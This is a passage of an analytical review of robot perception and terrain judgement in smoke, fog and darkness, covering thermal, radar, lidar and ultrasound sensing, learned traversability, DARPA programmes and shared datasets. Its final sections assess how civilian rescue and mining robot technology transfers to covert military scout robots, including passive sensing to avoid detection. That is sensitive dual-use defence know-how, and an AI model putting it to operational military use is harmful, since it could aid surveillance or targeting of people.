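A visual foundation model is a large network pretrained on very many images, whose learned features developers reuse for other tasks. Such models tend to tolerate rain and poor light better than small detectors, but they are often too slow for a robot. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) runs a foundation model beforehand to label real driving images taken in bad weather, then trains a small, fast detector on those labels. The detector improved substantially across 25 combinations of route, weather and lighting, and nobody had to draw thousands of boxes by hand. However, the labels are limited by the foundation model's accuracy, so a pedestrian it misses in fog is treated as background in the training data.

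Pretrained features also fail when the sensor changes. In *M2P2*, Datar, Pokhrel and colleagues (2024) gave thermal images to Depth Anything V2, a foundation model with 335 million weights that estimates distances from a single picture. Only 3 per cent of its estimates were within 25 per cent of the true distance, compared with 82 per cent for a 31-million-weight network that they trained on their own thermal images. The large model had no training on thermal images, so a fairer test would fine-tune it on the same data, and it might well do better than the small one. Still, the result shows how useful a specialised dataset can be to someone who already has a good general model.

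### Thermal cameras, radar and ultrasound

Whether a wave gets through smoke or fog depends largely on how its wavelength compares with the size of the particles or droplets. Smoke strongly scatters visible light, which has wavelengths of 0.38 to 0.7 micrometres, but barely scatters the 8 to 14 micrometre infrared that thermal cameras use. Fog droplets are larger than smoke particles, from about 1 to 40 micrometres, so thermal cameras probably work less well in fog than in smoke. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which fog hardly affects.

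Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which fog, smoke and dust weaken on the way out and again on the way back. The returning signal falls to exp(−2βd) of its clear-air strength, where β is the extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the target. In fog with β = 0.03 per metre, that leaves 30 per cent at 20 metres and 0.25 per cent at 100 metres. Nearby droplets also reflect the laser, which creates false points in empty air. In the thickest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres.

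Jain and colleagues combined thermal and colour cameras on a drone to reconstruct buildings behind smoke. Their software works out where each picture was taken, then uses the thermal images alone to build a coarse 3D model from many small, soft blobs. Finally, it adds the colour images and a second set of blobs for the smoke. These smoke blobs can move and appear mostly in the colour images. Leaving them out gives a view of the scene in clear air.

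On ten synthetic scenes, this method scored 19.9 decibels for similarity to the true picture, against 15.1 when it used only colour images, a reduction of about two-thirds in squared error. Similarity scores of this kind did not predict detection in the fog simulation, so they are weak evidence of whether a robot would find more victims. The researchers also flew the drone through real smoke with their county's fire department. The results look convincing, but the team had no exactly matching smoke-free images to score them against.

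The method takes about an hour and forty minutes per scene on a powerful workstation, which is fast enough to plan a later entry into the building but far too slow to steer a robot. It fails when very dense smoke hides the whole scene, and smoke close to the flames can be hot enough to glow in the thermal image.

Thermal images can also mislead a robot because they show the temperature of surfaces, not the heat the robot would meet on its way to them. In *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots*, Wagner, Rao and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged Spot robot estimate a fire's size from its thermal image and calculate how the radiation weakened with distance. Spot walked straight over a propane burner when it was off but took a detour when it was lit, and the detour was wider when the operators chose a larger safety margin.

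In *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tried to show that radar can take over when lidar fails. Odometry means working out one's position from one's own movements, which a robot has to do underground because GPS does not reach it. Their wheeled robot carried a lidar, six small radars and a motion sensor along an L-shaped path of 26 metres in a tunnel in northern Sweden, once in clear air, once in dense artificial smoke and once in light artificial smoke.

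The robot made five estimates of its position, four from different sets of radars and one from lidar. The software combined these estimates four at a time, leaving out a different one each time. It compared each of the five results with the combination of all five estimates, dropped any result whose difference fell outside a continually updated range, and took a weighted average of the rest. This let the software exclude the lidar while the smoke was thick and use it again afterwards.

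The typical error was 2.17 (presumably metres), against 2.99 for a method that always used every sensor. Both figures come from the run without smoke and were measured against lidar, one of the sensors under test. A single forward radar did better than either method, with an error of 0.97, while six radars together did worse, with 3.98. In smoke, the lidar's estimate deteriorated badly and the combined estimate continued, but the team could check it only against tape-measured lengths. The experiment therefore supports the claim that radar keeps a robot roughly on track in smoke, but it doesn't quantify any gain in accuracy there from combining sensors.

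Although radar is immune to fog, adding it to a detector does not always improve detection much. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a detector that already used cameras and lidar, average precision rose by about 0.01 at every fog density. Their radar faced forwards and covered less than half of the labelled vehicles, which may partly explain why the gain was so small.

Ultrasound also passes through fog, but only over short distances. Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026), in *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots*, built a 16-centimetre drone that navigates by echolocation. Two sensors emit chirps and detect the echoes. The delay gives the distance to an obstacle, and the difference between the two sensors gives its direction. Propeller noise makes a pole one metre away hard to detect, so the team put a foam shield around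 the sensors and trained a network called Saranga to find faint echoes across 32 successive measurements.

The drone flew through an indoor course without a collision in 18 of 20 flights in fog so thick that cameras could see less than 0.75 metres. It succeeded in all 20 flights in near darkness and in 15 of 20 in artificial snow. In three forests it succeeded 77 to 91 per cent of the time. Its sensing range was only 1.66 metres, and it often detected thin poles less than 40 centimetres away, too late to avoid them. Raising its speed from one to two metres per second cut its success rate on a sparse course from 100 to 73 per cent.

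This drone is robust but has almost no visual acuity. It can avoid a person in thick fog but cannot tell that the obstacle is a person, so it would need another sensor to find a survivor or an enemy. This kind of obstacle avoidance mainly helps a robot move, and helps much less with observation or choosing a target.

### Stand-ins for smoke

Few of these tests involved a real fire. The smoke in the Swedish tunnel came from a theatrical fog machine using water-based fluid, and the Saranga drone also flew through machine-made fog. Such fog is safe to work in and blocks cameras and lidar convincingly, but it lacks the soot and heat of a burning building, both of which can affect sensors and damage a robot.

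Simulated fires can also make a test too easy. In *VULCAN*, Liu and Yan (2026) added smoke and flames to 36 scanned interiors and had teams of virtual robots search them. The scans contained no people, so the robots searched for chairs, sofas, beds and other household objects, which don't move or hide as a frightened child might. The success rates of the four existing search methods tested fell by less than four percentage points, and the best planner's fell only from 66.6 to 66.0 per cent, though Liu and Yan call the loss of performance substantial. The clearest effect was on one simple method, which needed 22 per cent more steps. Either these methods are surprisingly robust or the simulated fire did not hide enough.

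*HorusEye* (Yara, 2026) tested how well several models that take images and text could find a described person in 3,811 photographs, and in versions of them with added fog, added smoke or a "thermal" effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, placed its boxes with an average overlap of 0.64 on the originals, 0.57 in both fog and smoke, and 0.40 on the thermal versions. Qwen2-VL, a small open model, fell from 0.59 on the originals to 0.21 on the thermal versions. Yara concludes that thermal imagery is the hardest condition, but the label "thermal" is misleading here because the images are photographs with an effect added.

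Those pictures contain no information about heat. Yara made them by turning colour photographs grey, using nearly the same formula that the small camera-mounted detector circuit applies to ordinary pictures. In a real thermal image, unlike a grey photograph, a person in a dark room looks bright because skin is warm, and the words on a label may vanish because the ink and paper are the same temperature. The experiment measured how a model performs without colour, and some of the drop may come from descriptions that mention colour, such as a red shirt.

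When Gemini had to classify a person as standing, sitting or lying down, cropping the picture to that person raised its accuracy from 94 to 98 per cent in colour images but lowered it from 94 to 68 per cent in greyscale. Yara suggests that without colour the model depends more on surroundings such as chairs and beds. Zooming in often helps with small details, but it may therefore reduce accuracy in poor pictures unless the model also gets the whole scene.

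### Active and passive sensing

An active sensor emits energy and measures what comes back. Lidar, radar and ultrasound are active, and so is a camera that relies on the robot's lamp. A passive sensor, such as an ordinary or thermal camera, only receives what the scene already gives off or reflects.

A rescue team can use both freely because nobody is trying to find and shoot its robot, and a visible light may reassure a trapped person. For a force that wants to stay hidden, every emission is a risk, because anyone with a suitable detector may pick up a laser or radar before the robot detects them. The risk varies with the sensor. An ultrasound chirp with a useful range of only 1.66 metres would probably reveal little more than the drone's propeller noise already does.

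Datar and colleagues built their dataset for robots that have to drive in the dark without emitting anything. They say active sensors are less suitable for covert operations, "e.g., in military settings", and also list search and rescue among the uses of outdoor robots. Three of the twelve authors work at the US Army Research Laboratory and the rest at George Mason University, and the paper names no funder.

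Their wheeled robot carried a high-resolution thermal camera, two colour cameras, GPS, motion sensors and an event camera. Each pixel in an event camera registers only changes in brightness, so the camera is fast and works in dimmer light than an ordinary one. People drove the robot for about ten hours and 32 kilometres along paved paths and dirt trails and through dense forest, from dusk to complete darkness. The robot also carried a lidar, but only to record true distances for training a network. Once trained, the network needs only the thermal camera, so data collected with an active sensor on a quiet evening in a park can produce a robot that senses its surroundings passively.

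The team trained a small network on thermal images alone to imitate the human drivers, then let it steer the robot along a 3.6-kilometre trail, mostly in total darkness. It finished with 11 human interventions, about one every 330 metres. Most happened because the pavement and the gravel beside it were at nearly the same temperature, so the thermal images didn't show the edge of the path, which would have been easy to see with a colour camera in daylight.

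In another test, the software used thermal and event images to track the robot's position over 157.5 metres of trail. The error was 8.8 metres, and it grew to between 11.6 and 12.8 metres when the researchers discarded some of the event data to simulate darker conditions. Errors this large would not keep a robot on a narrow path, although other sensors could correct them.

Datar and colleagues conclude that passive sensing makes off-road driving in extreme darkness possible, but their long drive was on a paved trail, so it supports a more modest claim. At this level of skill, the robot also needs a remote operator to step in every few hundred metres. That requires a radio link and a stream of images, and the transmissions give away both robot and operator. Better autonomy may therefore matter as much as passive sensors for covert use.

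Passive sensing is not a reliable sign of military intent either. Firefighters use thermal cameras because infrared passes through smoke, and a scout might use the same camera because it emits nothing. Madhan Rao and Xuesu Xiao worked on both the dataset and the Spot robot that walked around the propane fire. Both projects calibrated their thermal cameras with a heated checkerboard, since a printed one is invisible in infrared.

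## How a robot judges hard terrain

A robot that can see in smoke or darkness still has to work out where it can go. This task is called traversability estimation, and it was one of the aids that the operators at the German chemical plant lacked. *Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) includes in traversability both whether the robot can cross the ground and how hard the crossing would be. A crossing may be hard because it takes time or energy, or because the robot could be damaged or get stuck.

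How hard terrain is to cross depends on the robot as well as the ground. A four-legged robot can climb stairs that would stop a wheeled one, and a tracked excavator can drive through a ditch that would trap a small rover. In *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments*, Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) built a network that takes these differences into account. They used a model that handles images and text to score, from a written description of each robot, how well that robot copes with each of ten kinds of terrain. The network combines those scores with the camera picture. Replacing the wheeled robot's scores with the legged robot's raised the network's rating by 14 per cent for paths that people had drawn for legged robots, but by only 3 per cent for paths drawn for wheeled robots.

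The network is still only slightly better than guessing at telling which ground suits which robot. Given two random patches, each suited to only one of the robots, it ranked them correctly 54 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In field trials, a legged Spot robot completed a forest route in all ten attempts without a collision, and a small wheeled robot stayed off a staircase in seven out of ten. The three failures came from the planner, which cut across ground that the network had correctly marked as dangerous. Each robot had its own course, so the trials don't show how the two would handle the same ground.

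### Grass, a rock, mud and a ditch

Robots usually measure the shape of the ground with lidar or stereo cameras. Shape is a good guide to walls and tree trunks, but tall grass reflects laser pulses much as a solid obstacle does, so a robot that relies on shape may stop at the edge of a meadow it could easily cross.

A rock hidden in the grass can cause the opposite mistake. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) simulated this case. A system that used only shape rated the grass and the rock as almost equally risky, headed straight for the goal and drove over the rock. Its peak vertical acceleration was about 76 m/s², nearly eight times gravity. The paper's system, TRAIL, also predicts how bumpy the ground will be. It steered around the rock and peaked at 4.4 m/s².

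Mud can be flat and still dangerous because wheels may slip on it, and lidar can't measure grip. When Jia and colleagues sent a small wheeled robot along a 370-metre outdoor route, people had to intervene eight times, five of them because the wheels slipped on wet ground. The team mostly blames the tyres but also suggests adding wet ground to the training data.

Whether a robot can cross a ditch depends partly on its speed. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, point out that a car may get stuck at the bottom at a moderate speed and clear the same ditch at a higher one. They describe the cost of each patch of ground with a bell curve:

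T(v) = A · exp(−(v − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here v is the robot's speed, A is the highest cost, μ is the speed at which that cost occurs, and σ sets how quickly the cost falls as v moves away from μ. Suppose a ditch has A = 0.9, μ = 3 metres per second and σ = 1. The cost is 0.9 at 3 metres per second, 0.12 at 1 and 0.01 at 6, so the robot should either crawl through or jump. A tree has a high cost at every speed. A network estimates A, μ and σ once for the whole map, and the planner can then compare many speeds without running the network again.

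In simulation, this method reduced detours around ditches and bumps by an average of 75 per cent compared with the same planner using one fixed penalty for each place. A one-fifth-scale car also jumped a snow-filled ditch outdoors, reaching its goal in 2.0 seconds instead of 5.0. To avoid wrecking the car, the team drove it at no more than 6.5 metres per second when collecting data, so the estimates for faster driving rely on simulation.

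### Maps of shape and tables of terrain

The oldest method is purely geometric. The robot builds a height map, a grid that stores the height of the ground in each cell, and calculates slope, roughness and the size of any step between neighbouring cells. It rates steeper or rougher cells as harder to cross. The method needs no training, and an engineer can check every number.

Geometric planning still works well when the obstacles are solid. *Multimodal embodiment-aware navigation transformer* (Dezons, Picard and colleagues, 2026) compared several learned systems with a conventional geometric planner in three simulated open fields, with 100 goals in each. The geometric planner reached 66, 89 and 100 per cent of the goals and never hit anything. The team's own learned system reached 79, 61 and 76 per cent, and every failure was a collision. But the geometric planner needs careful retuning for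 each new robot. When it fails, it tends to get stuck, which is usually better for a rescue team than a crash.

Another method sorts the ground into classes. People mark the pixels of training images as grass, gravel, water and so on, a network learns to recognise each class, and an engineer gives each class a score. *SAM-VTP* (Hoefs, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists these scores for a standard wheeled robot. Paved surfaces score 1.00, compacted ground 0.90, firm natural ground 0.80, vegetation 0.70, loose debris 0.55, dense low vegetation 0.40 and blocked ground 0. The researchers multiply the score by a factor for slope, which stays at 1 up to 12 degrees and falls steadily to 0.3 at 35 degrees, and by a similar factor for roughness. The scores reflect the researchers' judgement of which surfaces are easier, not measurements.

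Off-road images are hard to label in large numbers because deciding where a robot can drive takes fine judgement, according to *Online-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning with Visual Foundation Models for Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2024). Hoefs and colleagues avoided this problem by training in a simulator, which supplies the class of every pixel, but even a perfect label of "grass" doesn't show whether there is a rock underneath.

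### A planner chooses between two routes

A cost map turns such scores into a route. For example, a map might have two rows of cells, each 5 metres across. The upper row is a level gravel track (score 0.90). The lower row is grass (0.70), and its two middle cells lie on a slope of 23.5 degrees, halfway between the two limits in the table, so their score falls to 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455. One simple way to get a cost per metre is to divide 1 by the score.

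| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel track | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Grass | 1.4 (start) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 (goal) |

Jia and colleagues calculate the cost of a step between two cells by multiplying the cells' average cost by the distance between their centres. Going straight through the grass takes five steps, or 25 metres, and costs about 43. Going up to the track, along it and back down takes 35 metres but costs only about 40, so the planner takes the longer route.

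If every cell scored 0.90 for a legged robot, the direct route would have a total penalty of about 28 and the detour 39, so the robot would go straight. The wheeled robot would switch to the grass if cells 3 and 4 of the track turned out to be muddy and their score dropped to 0.5, because the detour's penalty would then be about 49.

Real maps have far too many routes to compare one by one, so TRAIL finds its first route with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total cost. This estimate is the cost so far plus a minimum for the remainder, which is the straight-line distance to the goal times the lowest cost on the map. Because that minimum is never too high, A* finds the lowest-cost route on the map. That route may still be a bad one if the map is wrong about the mud.

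### Learning from jolts and slips

In self-supervised learning, a robot gets its labels from its own experience. It photographs the ground ahead, crosses it, and records how much it shook or slipped. It can then attach that measurement to the part of the photograph that shows where its wheels or feet went.

Mattamala and colleagues measure how far the robot falls short of the speed it was supposed to reach. They calculate

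e = ½[(v̄ₓ − vₓ)² + (v̄ᵧ − vᵧ)²]

where v̄ is the commanded speed and v the actual speed, forwards and sideways. They smooth e over time and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

τ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(e − e₀)))

The constants k and e₀ depend on the robot. With k = 20 and e₀ = 0.1, a robot that keeps up with a command of 1 metre per second scores 0.88. If mud slows it to 0.4 metres per second, e is 0.18 and the score is 0.17. The next time the camera sees similar mud, the robot can avoid it.

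TRAIL instead measures bumpiness by averaging the robot's vertical acceleration over a tenth of a second and dividing by speed, because the same ground shakes a faster robot more. The planner then weighs travel time against jolting by choosing the speed v that minimises w/v + u·b·v, where b is the predicted bumpiness and w and u are weights. The best speed is √(w/(u·b)), so ground four times as bumpy halves the speed. The researchers usually raise b to a higher power, which makes the robot slow down more sharply as bumpiness increases.

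With this method, a robot learns only about ground it has driven on, so it learns little about the worst ground, which its drivers avoid. Jia and colleagues compared TRAIL with WayFASTER, an earlier system that learns from wheel slip, and with a purely geometric system. Each system ran 15 short outdoor trials among tree trunks, roots and tall vegetation. TRAIL reached the goal 13 times, the geometric system 4 times and WayFASTER once. The geometric system avoided grass it could have crossed. WayFASTER hit obstacles, probably because its training data contained no collisions. TRAIL combines geometry with learned estimates of bumpiness, and the result suggests that each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

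In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) assembled 43,000 images from about 45 kilometres of the Perseverance rover's travels. The label is slip, which is the difference between the rover's movement as measured by its wheels and as measured by its cameras, divided by the distance the wheels turned. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 1 metre but the rover moves 0.7 metres straight ahead, slip is 0.3. High slip is rare in the data, so the team trained its network to rank patches of ground by slip rather than predict exact values. The network ranked a random hazardous spot above a random safe one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier method.

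In a later test on Earth, a similar rover using the network steered around several boulders. The ground was mostly flat, and the rover's geometric planner can already detect large rocks. The test shows that the network works with that planner, but not that it would keep a rover out of soft sand.

### What visual foundation models changed

A visual foundation model helps a robot learn more from a little experience. The model turns each part of a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and two patches of grass usually get similar features even in different light. If the robot has crossed one patch, a small network can predict that the robot can probably cross the other.

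Mattamala and colleagues' robot divides each image into about 100 segments and uses features from DINO, a model pretrained on unlabelled images. A person drives the robot around while a small network trains on board, and after less than five minutes of training the robot can tell passable from impassable ground. Ground the robot hasn't crossed starts with a score of zero. A second network estimates how closely each segment resembles ground the robot has crossed, which helps distinguish unsafe ground from ground it hasn't tried. An earlier version drove itself for 1.4 kilometres in natural surroundings, according to *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (2023).

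*SALON* (2024) reports a system that adapts to new ground from as little as one hand-drawn label and performs nearly as well as methods that had 100 to 1,000 times as much data. When Jia and colleagues tried its published perception software in a simulated forest, the robot reached the goal in only 4 of 24 runs, compared with 23 for TRAIL, partly because the software missed rocks covered with leaves. They had to write their own planner for it, so the comparison may be unfair to SALON. Still, a foundation model can't produce useful features for a leaf-covered rock that looks like the rest of the forest floor.

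In *Velociraptor*, Triest, Sivaprakasam and colleagues (2025) use foundation-model features and geometry to try to replace both hand-tuned rules and hand-made labels. Zhao and colleagues explain that Velociraptor and SALON also learn how fast an expert drives on each kind of ground, such as slowly through vegetation. But both systems give the ground the same score at every speed, so they would still avoid a ditch that the robot could jump.

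More recent work addresses navigation by off-road robots, which often lack a map or GPS. Uncrewed Systems' *Self-supervised AI stack for off-road autonomous vehicles* describes a vehicle that tracks its own position and builds a local map as it drives. Such a map reaches only as far as the vehicle's depth sensors, so a robot that plans only within it can drive into a dead end. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, trained a network to pick promising directions from a single camera image. To make the training labels, they used a vehicle's driving experience to estimate how drivable the terrain was across a whole satellite image, calculated good routes to many distant points, and marked the directions in which those routes left the vehicle's view. The trained network does not need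 the satellite image.

Researchers tested a navigation system that looks beyond the local map on an all-terrain vehicle, using five courses that together required more than 1,500 metres of driving. People intervened twice, compared with 16 times when the vehicle planned only within its local map. They intervened because the ground was dangerous or the route led nowhere. Total time fell from 504 to 326 seconds, an average speed of roughly 17 kilometres per hour including the time people spent correcting the vehicle. The system does not store a promising direction once it is out of sight.

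A network that judges each picture separately may mark a patch of vegetation as safe, then unsafe, then safe again while the robot hardly moves. To address this, Hoefs and colleagues adapted SAM 2, a foundation model for outlining objects in video, which keeps a memory of recent pictures. The share of planning attempts that found no route fell from 32 to 10 per cent on a paved course and from 21 to 3 per cent on rough ground. The new system also had a depth camera, which the old one lacked, so it is unclear from the field trials how much of the improvement came from memory. The robot averaged only 0.18 metres per second, and on the rough site it kept getting stuck on tufts of grass, where the spinning of its wheels was counted as distance travelled.

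### DARPA's programmes and the shared datasets

Much of this research began with the US military. In the mid-2000s, DARPA's LAGR programme (Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles) gave every team the same small robot. Government testers ran the teams' software on courses the developers had not seen, usually several times, so that a robot could learn from earlier runs. Mattamala and colleagues credit LAGR with the first effort to build robots that generate their own labels in the field. One team used stereo cameras to measure nearby ground, then used those measurements to label similar-looking ground much farther away. This was an early form of the long-range method that Sivaprakasam and colleagues now use.

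The Subterranean Challenge, held from 2018 to 2021, resembled a rescue mission. Teams sent robots into tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and heated dummies representing survivors. At the final in Kentucky, the top two teams each found 23 of 40 objects, and CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize on a tie-break. Its members included groups from ETH Zurich and Oxford, which later developed Wild Visual Navigation. The challenge's robots relied heavily on geometry. Mattamala and colleagues describe systems that used 3D maps to calculate risk or the difficulty of a step. This approach suits rock and concrete better than it would a meadow.

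RACER, which began in 2021, aimed for speed. DARPA reported that vehicles in the first field experiment, held in the Californian desert in 2022, made more than 40 autonomous runs of about two miles each at just under 20 miles per hour. In Texas in late 2023, vehicles drove about 150 miles with nobody aboard, at up to 30 miles per hour, over ground the teams had not seen before. By these figures, off-road autonomy now works at useful speeds, but they don't include how often a person had to step in.

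The US military also funds some of the newer work. The Army Research Laboratory helped fund TRAIL, and the Office of Naval Research and DARPA helped fund the jumping car. *V-STRONG* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) comes from a RACER team at the University of Washington and carries the standard US defence marking for documents cleared for public release. It uses a foundation model to extend labels from a vehicle's tracks to the surrounding ground. Chiu and colleagues adopted that step for Mars in NASA-funded work.

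Military researchers also helped make the public datasets. Army Research Laboratory staff produced RUGD, a set of labelled off-road images, and worked with Texas A&M University on RELLIS-3D. The German armed forces' university in Munich and the civilian Fraunhofer institute produced GOOSE, and a later extension added data from an excavator and a legged robot. Carnegie Mellon University, another RACER team, produced TartanDrive and has published other off-road research with Army scientists. The author lists show that military laboratories were involved from the start, but not who paid for each dataset.

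The datasets now serve very different users. Dezons and colleagues include staff of AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency. They trained on 98.6 hours of driving but recorded or simulated only about one hour themselves. The rest came from existing datasets, including RELLIS-3D, TartanDrive and 75 hours from one dataset recorded on pavements. Capezzuto and colleagues, funded by a Brazilian state research foundation and the oil company Petrobras, also used TartanDrive. A university that refused to share new driving data with AMIAD would have withheld very little that the agency couldn't get elsewhere.

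### What known test sites leave out

Intervention rates from different trials are hard to compare because the robots and terrain differed. The robot of Jia and colleagues, which had to find its way between trees and over wet ground, needed help about every 46 metres. The robot of Sivaprakasam and colleagues, a large all-terrain vehicle, needed help about every 750 metres. The thermal-camera robot, which followed a paved trail in darkness, needed help about every 330 metres.

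The numbers are also small. If interventions occur at random, two in 1,500 metres is compatible with a true average of about one every 240 metres. Ten clean runs by Spot would meet NIST's standard for a rescue robot, but only for one forest route in one season.

Most of these robots also trained close to where the researchers tested them. Jia and colleagues collected their training data in a similar area, and a robot using Wild Visual Navigation learns on the ground it is about to cross. This is sensible for a farm or a quarry, where the robot will work in the same place for months. It is less useful in a collapsed building, where nobody can safely drive the robot around for five minutes first. In a trial, someone can intervene to put the robot back on course, but on Mars or in a burning factory, the first serious mistake may end the mission.

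Nobody at a test site is trying to trap the robot. A pit covered with branches and leaves would look much like ground the robot had crossed safely, so it would be likely to judge the pit safe from both its camera images and its experience. LAGR at least kept the courses secret from the developers, but in the university trials of 2025 and 2026 the developers chose the courses themselves.

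## What transfers to a military robot and what must be added

Adam Sadilek runs AIM, a company that automates bulldozers and other earthmoving machines. In Axios' *Air Force taps AIM for autonomous air base construction* (2026), he calls a typical mine "almost as hostile as a lot of the military settings", because mines tend to be remote, very hot or very cold, and poorly connected. This similarity is a reason to expect mining technology to work for an army, but it doesn't prove that it will. Thermal images of forests look rather like grey photographs, yet the large depth-estimation model that Datar and colleagues tested failed on thermal images.

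Transfer, as opposed to resemblance, means reuse that saves a measurable amount of effort. One way to express the saving is

saving = 1 − (effort to adapt the earlier work) / (effort to start from nothing)

In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), Stuart Young, who managed the agency's off-road driving programme, says that retraining a model for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. If "weeks" means 15 working days, retraining time has fallen by about 93 per cent (1 − 1/15). Organisations rarely publish both the old and new times, so most of the evidence shows that someone reused earlier work, but not how much effort that saved.

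### From ideas to whole robots

Someone who borrows only an idea still has to do nearly all the engineering. According to the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026), Army scientists approached the university researcher Byron Boots at a conference in 2018, where he was demonstrating machine learning on small radio-controlled cars. They invited him to apply it to military vehicles and gave him access to data, sensors and software. Boots co-founded a company, Overland AI, in 2022, and it showed its technology at a major Army experiment in 2025, seven years after that first meeting.

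Code can save much more, especially if both robots use the same software framework. The US Army's Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK) is a library of software for autonomous vehicles. MilitarySpot's *Marines Adopt Army Autonomous Software for ROGUE Vehicles* (2021) reports that the Marine Corps adopted it for an uncrewed vehicle that carries an anti-ship missile launcher. But Righetti and Boulanin point out that even experts may struggle to reuse published code that hasn't been properly tested and documented.

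Trained weights transfer well for general vision, but less well for judging how a particular vehicle will perform. *FLINT* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use visual foundation models "frozen", without changing any weights, and that features from one such model, DINOv3, work in new settings without further training. Chiu and colleagues still adapted pretrained features to the Perseverance rover's own driving record, because a network can't learn from pictures taken on Earth where that rover's wheels will slip. An army would probably have to do the same for each type of vehicle.

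A dataset's value to a military robot depends on the camera and the task. *Towards All-Day Perception for Off-Road Driving* (2026) presents 35 infrared and colour video sequences for training vehicles to find drivable ground. They were recorded by day, at dusk and at night on forest trails, on country roads and in high-altitude areas. The infrared camera has 640 pixels across a 32-degree field of view, so a person half a metre wide at 100 metres covers fewer than six pixels. The recordings would therefore help a scout robot drive in the dark much more than they would help it recognise anyone.

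Sensors are easy to move between robots, but one that works on a slow robot may not suit a fast one. The night-driving sensors of Datar and colleagues fit in a 2-kilogram frame that mounts on most mobile robots. The thermal camera occasionally stops for about 0.4 seconds to recalibrate. During that pause, the robot travels less than 40 centimetres at its average speed of 0.95 metres per second. At 20 miles per hour, it would travel about 3.6 metres without a new thermal image.

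A whole robot needs the least adaptation when its new job is the same as its old one. For example, the US Army plans to turn medium-sized commercial bulldozers into combat engineer vehicles with modular armour against mine blasts (Peck, 2026, *US Army looks to transform commercial bulldozers for combat*). A robot built for a different job may be the wrong shape. At the German chemical plant, Lichtenfeld and colleagues chose a robot compact enough for people to carry up a narrow staircase. A scout that has to cross fields and ditches with nobody there to carry it needs more size and range.

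### A plant robot and a scout compared

The table compares an inspection robot for mines and burnt factories with a military scout. The scout's task, taken from DARPA's account, is to go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory in place of human scouts, without relying on GPS or a planned route.

| Function | Inspection robot | Military scout | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Debris, stairs and wet floors, at low speed | Open country, vegetation and ditches, often at high speed | Methods are shared; the network needs retraining for the ground and vehicle |
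| Mapping | One building or tunnel, often with advice from people who know it | Many kilometres of unfamiliar ground | Methods are shared; accuracy over long distances may be missing |
| Detecting people | Survivors and workers | People who may be far away or hiding | Detectors need retraining; any judgement of who is a lawful target is missing |
| Endurance | Minutes or hours, with a crew nearby | Hours or longer, with no crew nearby | Energy supply and remote reliability may be missing |
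| Communications | Hundreds of metres, through walls | Many kilometres, possibly with jamming | Independent operation is shared; a protected radio link is missing |
| Detectability | Rarely matters | Light, radio, noise and heat can all give it away | Mostly missing |
| Opponent | None | Watches, deceives and adapts | Missing |

Movement and mapping transfer best. Both robots have to judge slopes and obstacles, and both can use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while working out its own position on it. The main difficulty for the scout is distance. Datar and colleagues measured a position error of 8.8 metres over 157.5 metres with passive cameras. If that error grew in proportion to distance, it would reach about 670 metres after 12 kilometres. DARPA's vehicles navigate without GPS, but DARPA doesn't claim they do so with passive sensors alone.

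A detector for people transfers only partly. Unlike most survivors, enemy soldiers usually don't want the robot to find them, so a network trained on people in rubble would need new examples of distant or camouflaged people. Detecting a person still wouldn't show whether they are a lawful target, and inspection robots have no use for software that judges this.

The scout's return trip is 24 to 30 kilometres, which would take Datar and colleagues' robot seven to nine hours at its average speed, not counting time spent watching. A vehicle at 20 miles per hour could do it in under an hour, but it would probably be larger and louder. Repairs are also harder far from a workshop. After the mission at the chemical plant, the crew had to replace seals and tracks that the corrosive surroundings had damaged.

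Working in mines prepares a robot better for the scout's communication problems than working in burning factories does. At the chemical plant, the crew needed two radio relays on nearby roofs to control the robot from just over 200 metres away, and the scout has to go at least 60 times as far. AIM's machines are designed for places with hardly any connection. GeekWire's *Earth first, Mars later* describes how they use onboard computers to build 3D maps and make decisions, without depending on continuous GPS or a link to the cloud. A scout needs the same independence, but unlike a bulldozer in a quarry, it also needs a way to send back what it finds without revealing its position.

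How much transfers to a military robot depends on the job as much as on the technology. AIM's machines map their surroundings with lidar, which emits laser light that could expose a hidden scout. Switching to passive cameras would mean retraining much of the vision software, and the robot would still give off engine noise, heat and radio signals. Lidar is fine for repairing a runway on friendly territory.

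Civilian developers have little reason to prepare for an intelligent opponent. Righetti and Boulanin warn that someone could tamper with open datasets to corrupt the models trained on them, and that most users of one popular robotics framework admit to spending too little on cybersecurity. An army that adopts open software has to deal with both problems and find out how the robot responds when people try to trick it. In November 2025, soldiers playing the enemy in a live US exercise used DARPA's vehicles for long-range reconnaissance. DARPA quotes a sergeant who liked the system, but gives no figures on how often the other side found or fooled it.

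### The Robot Operating System and its military version

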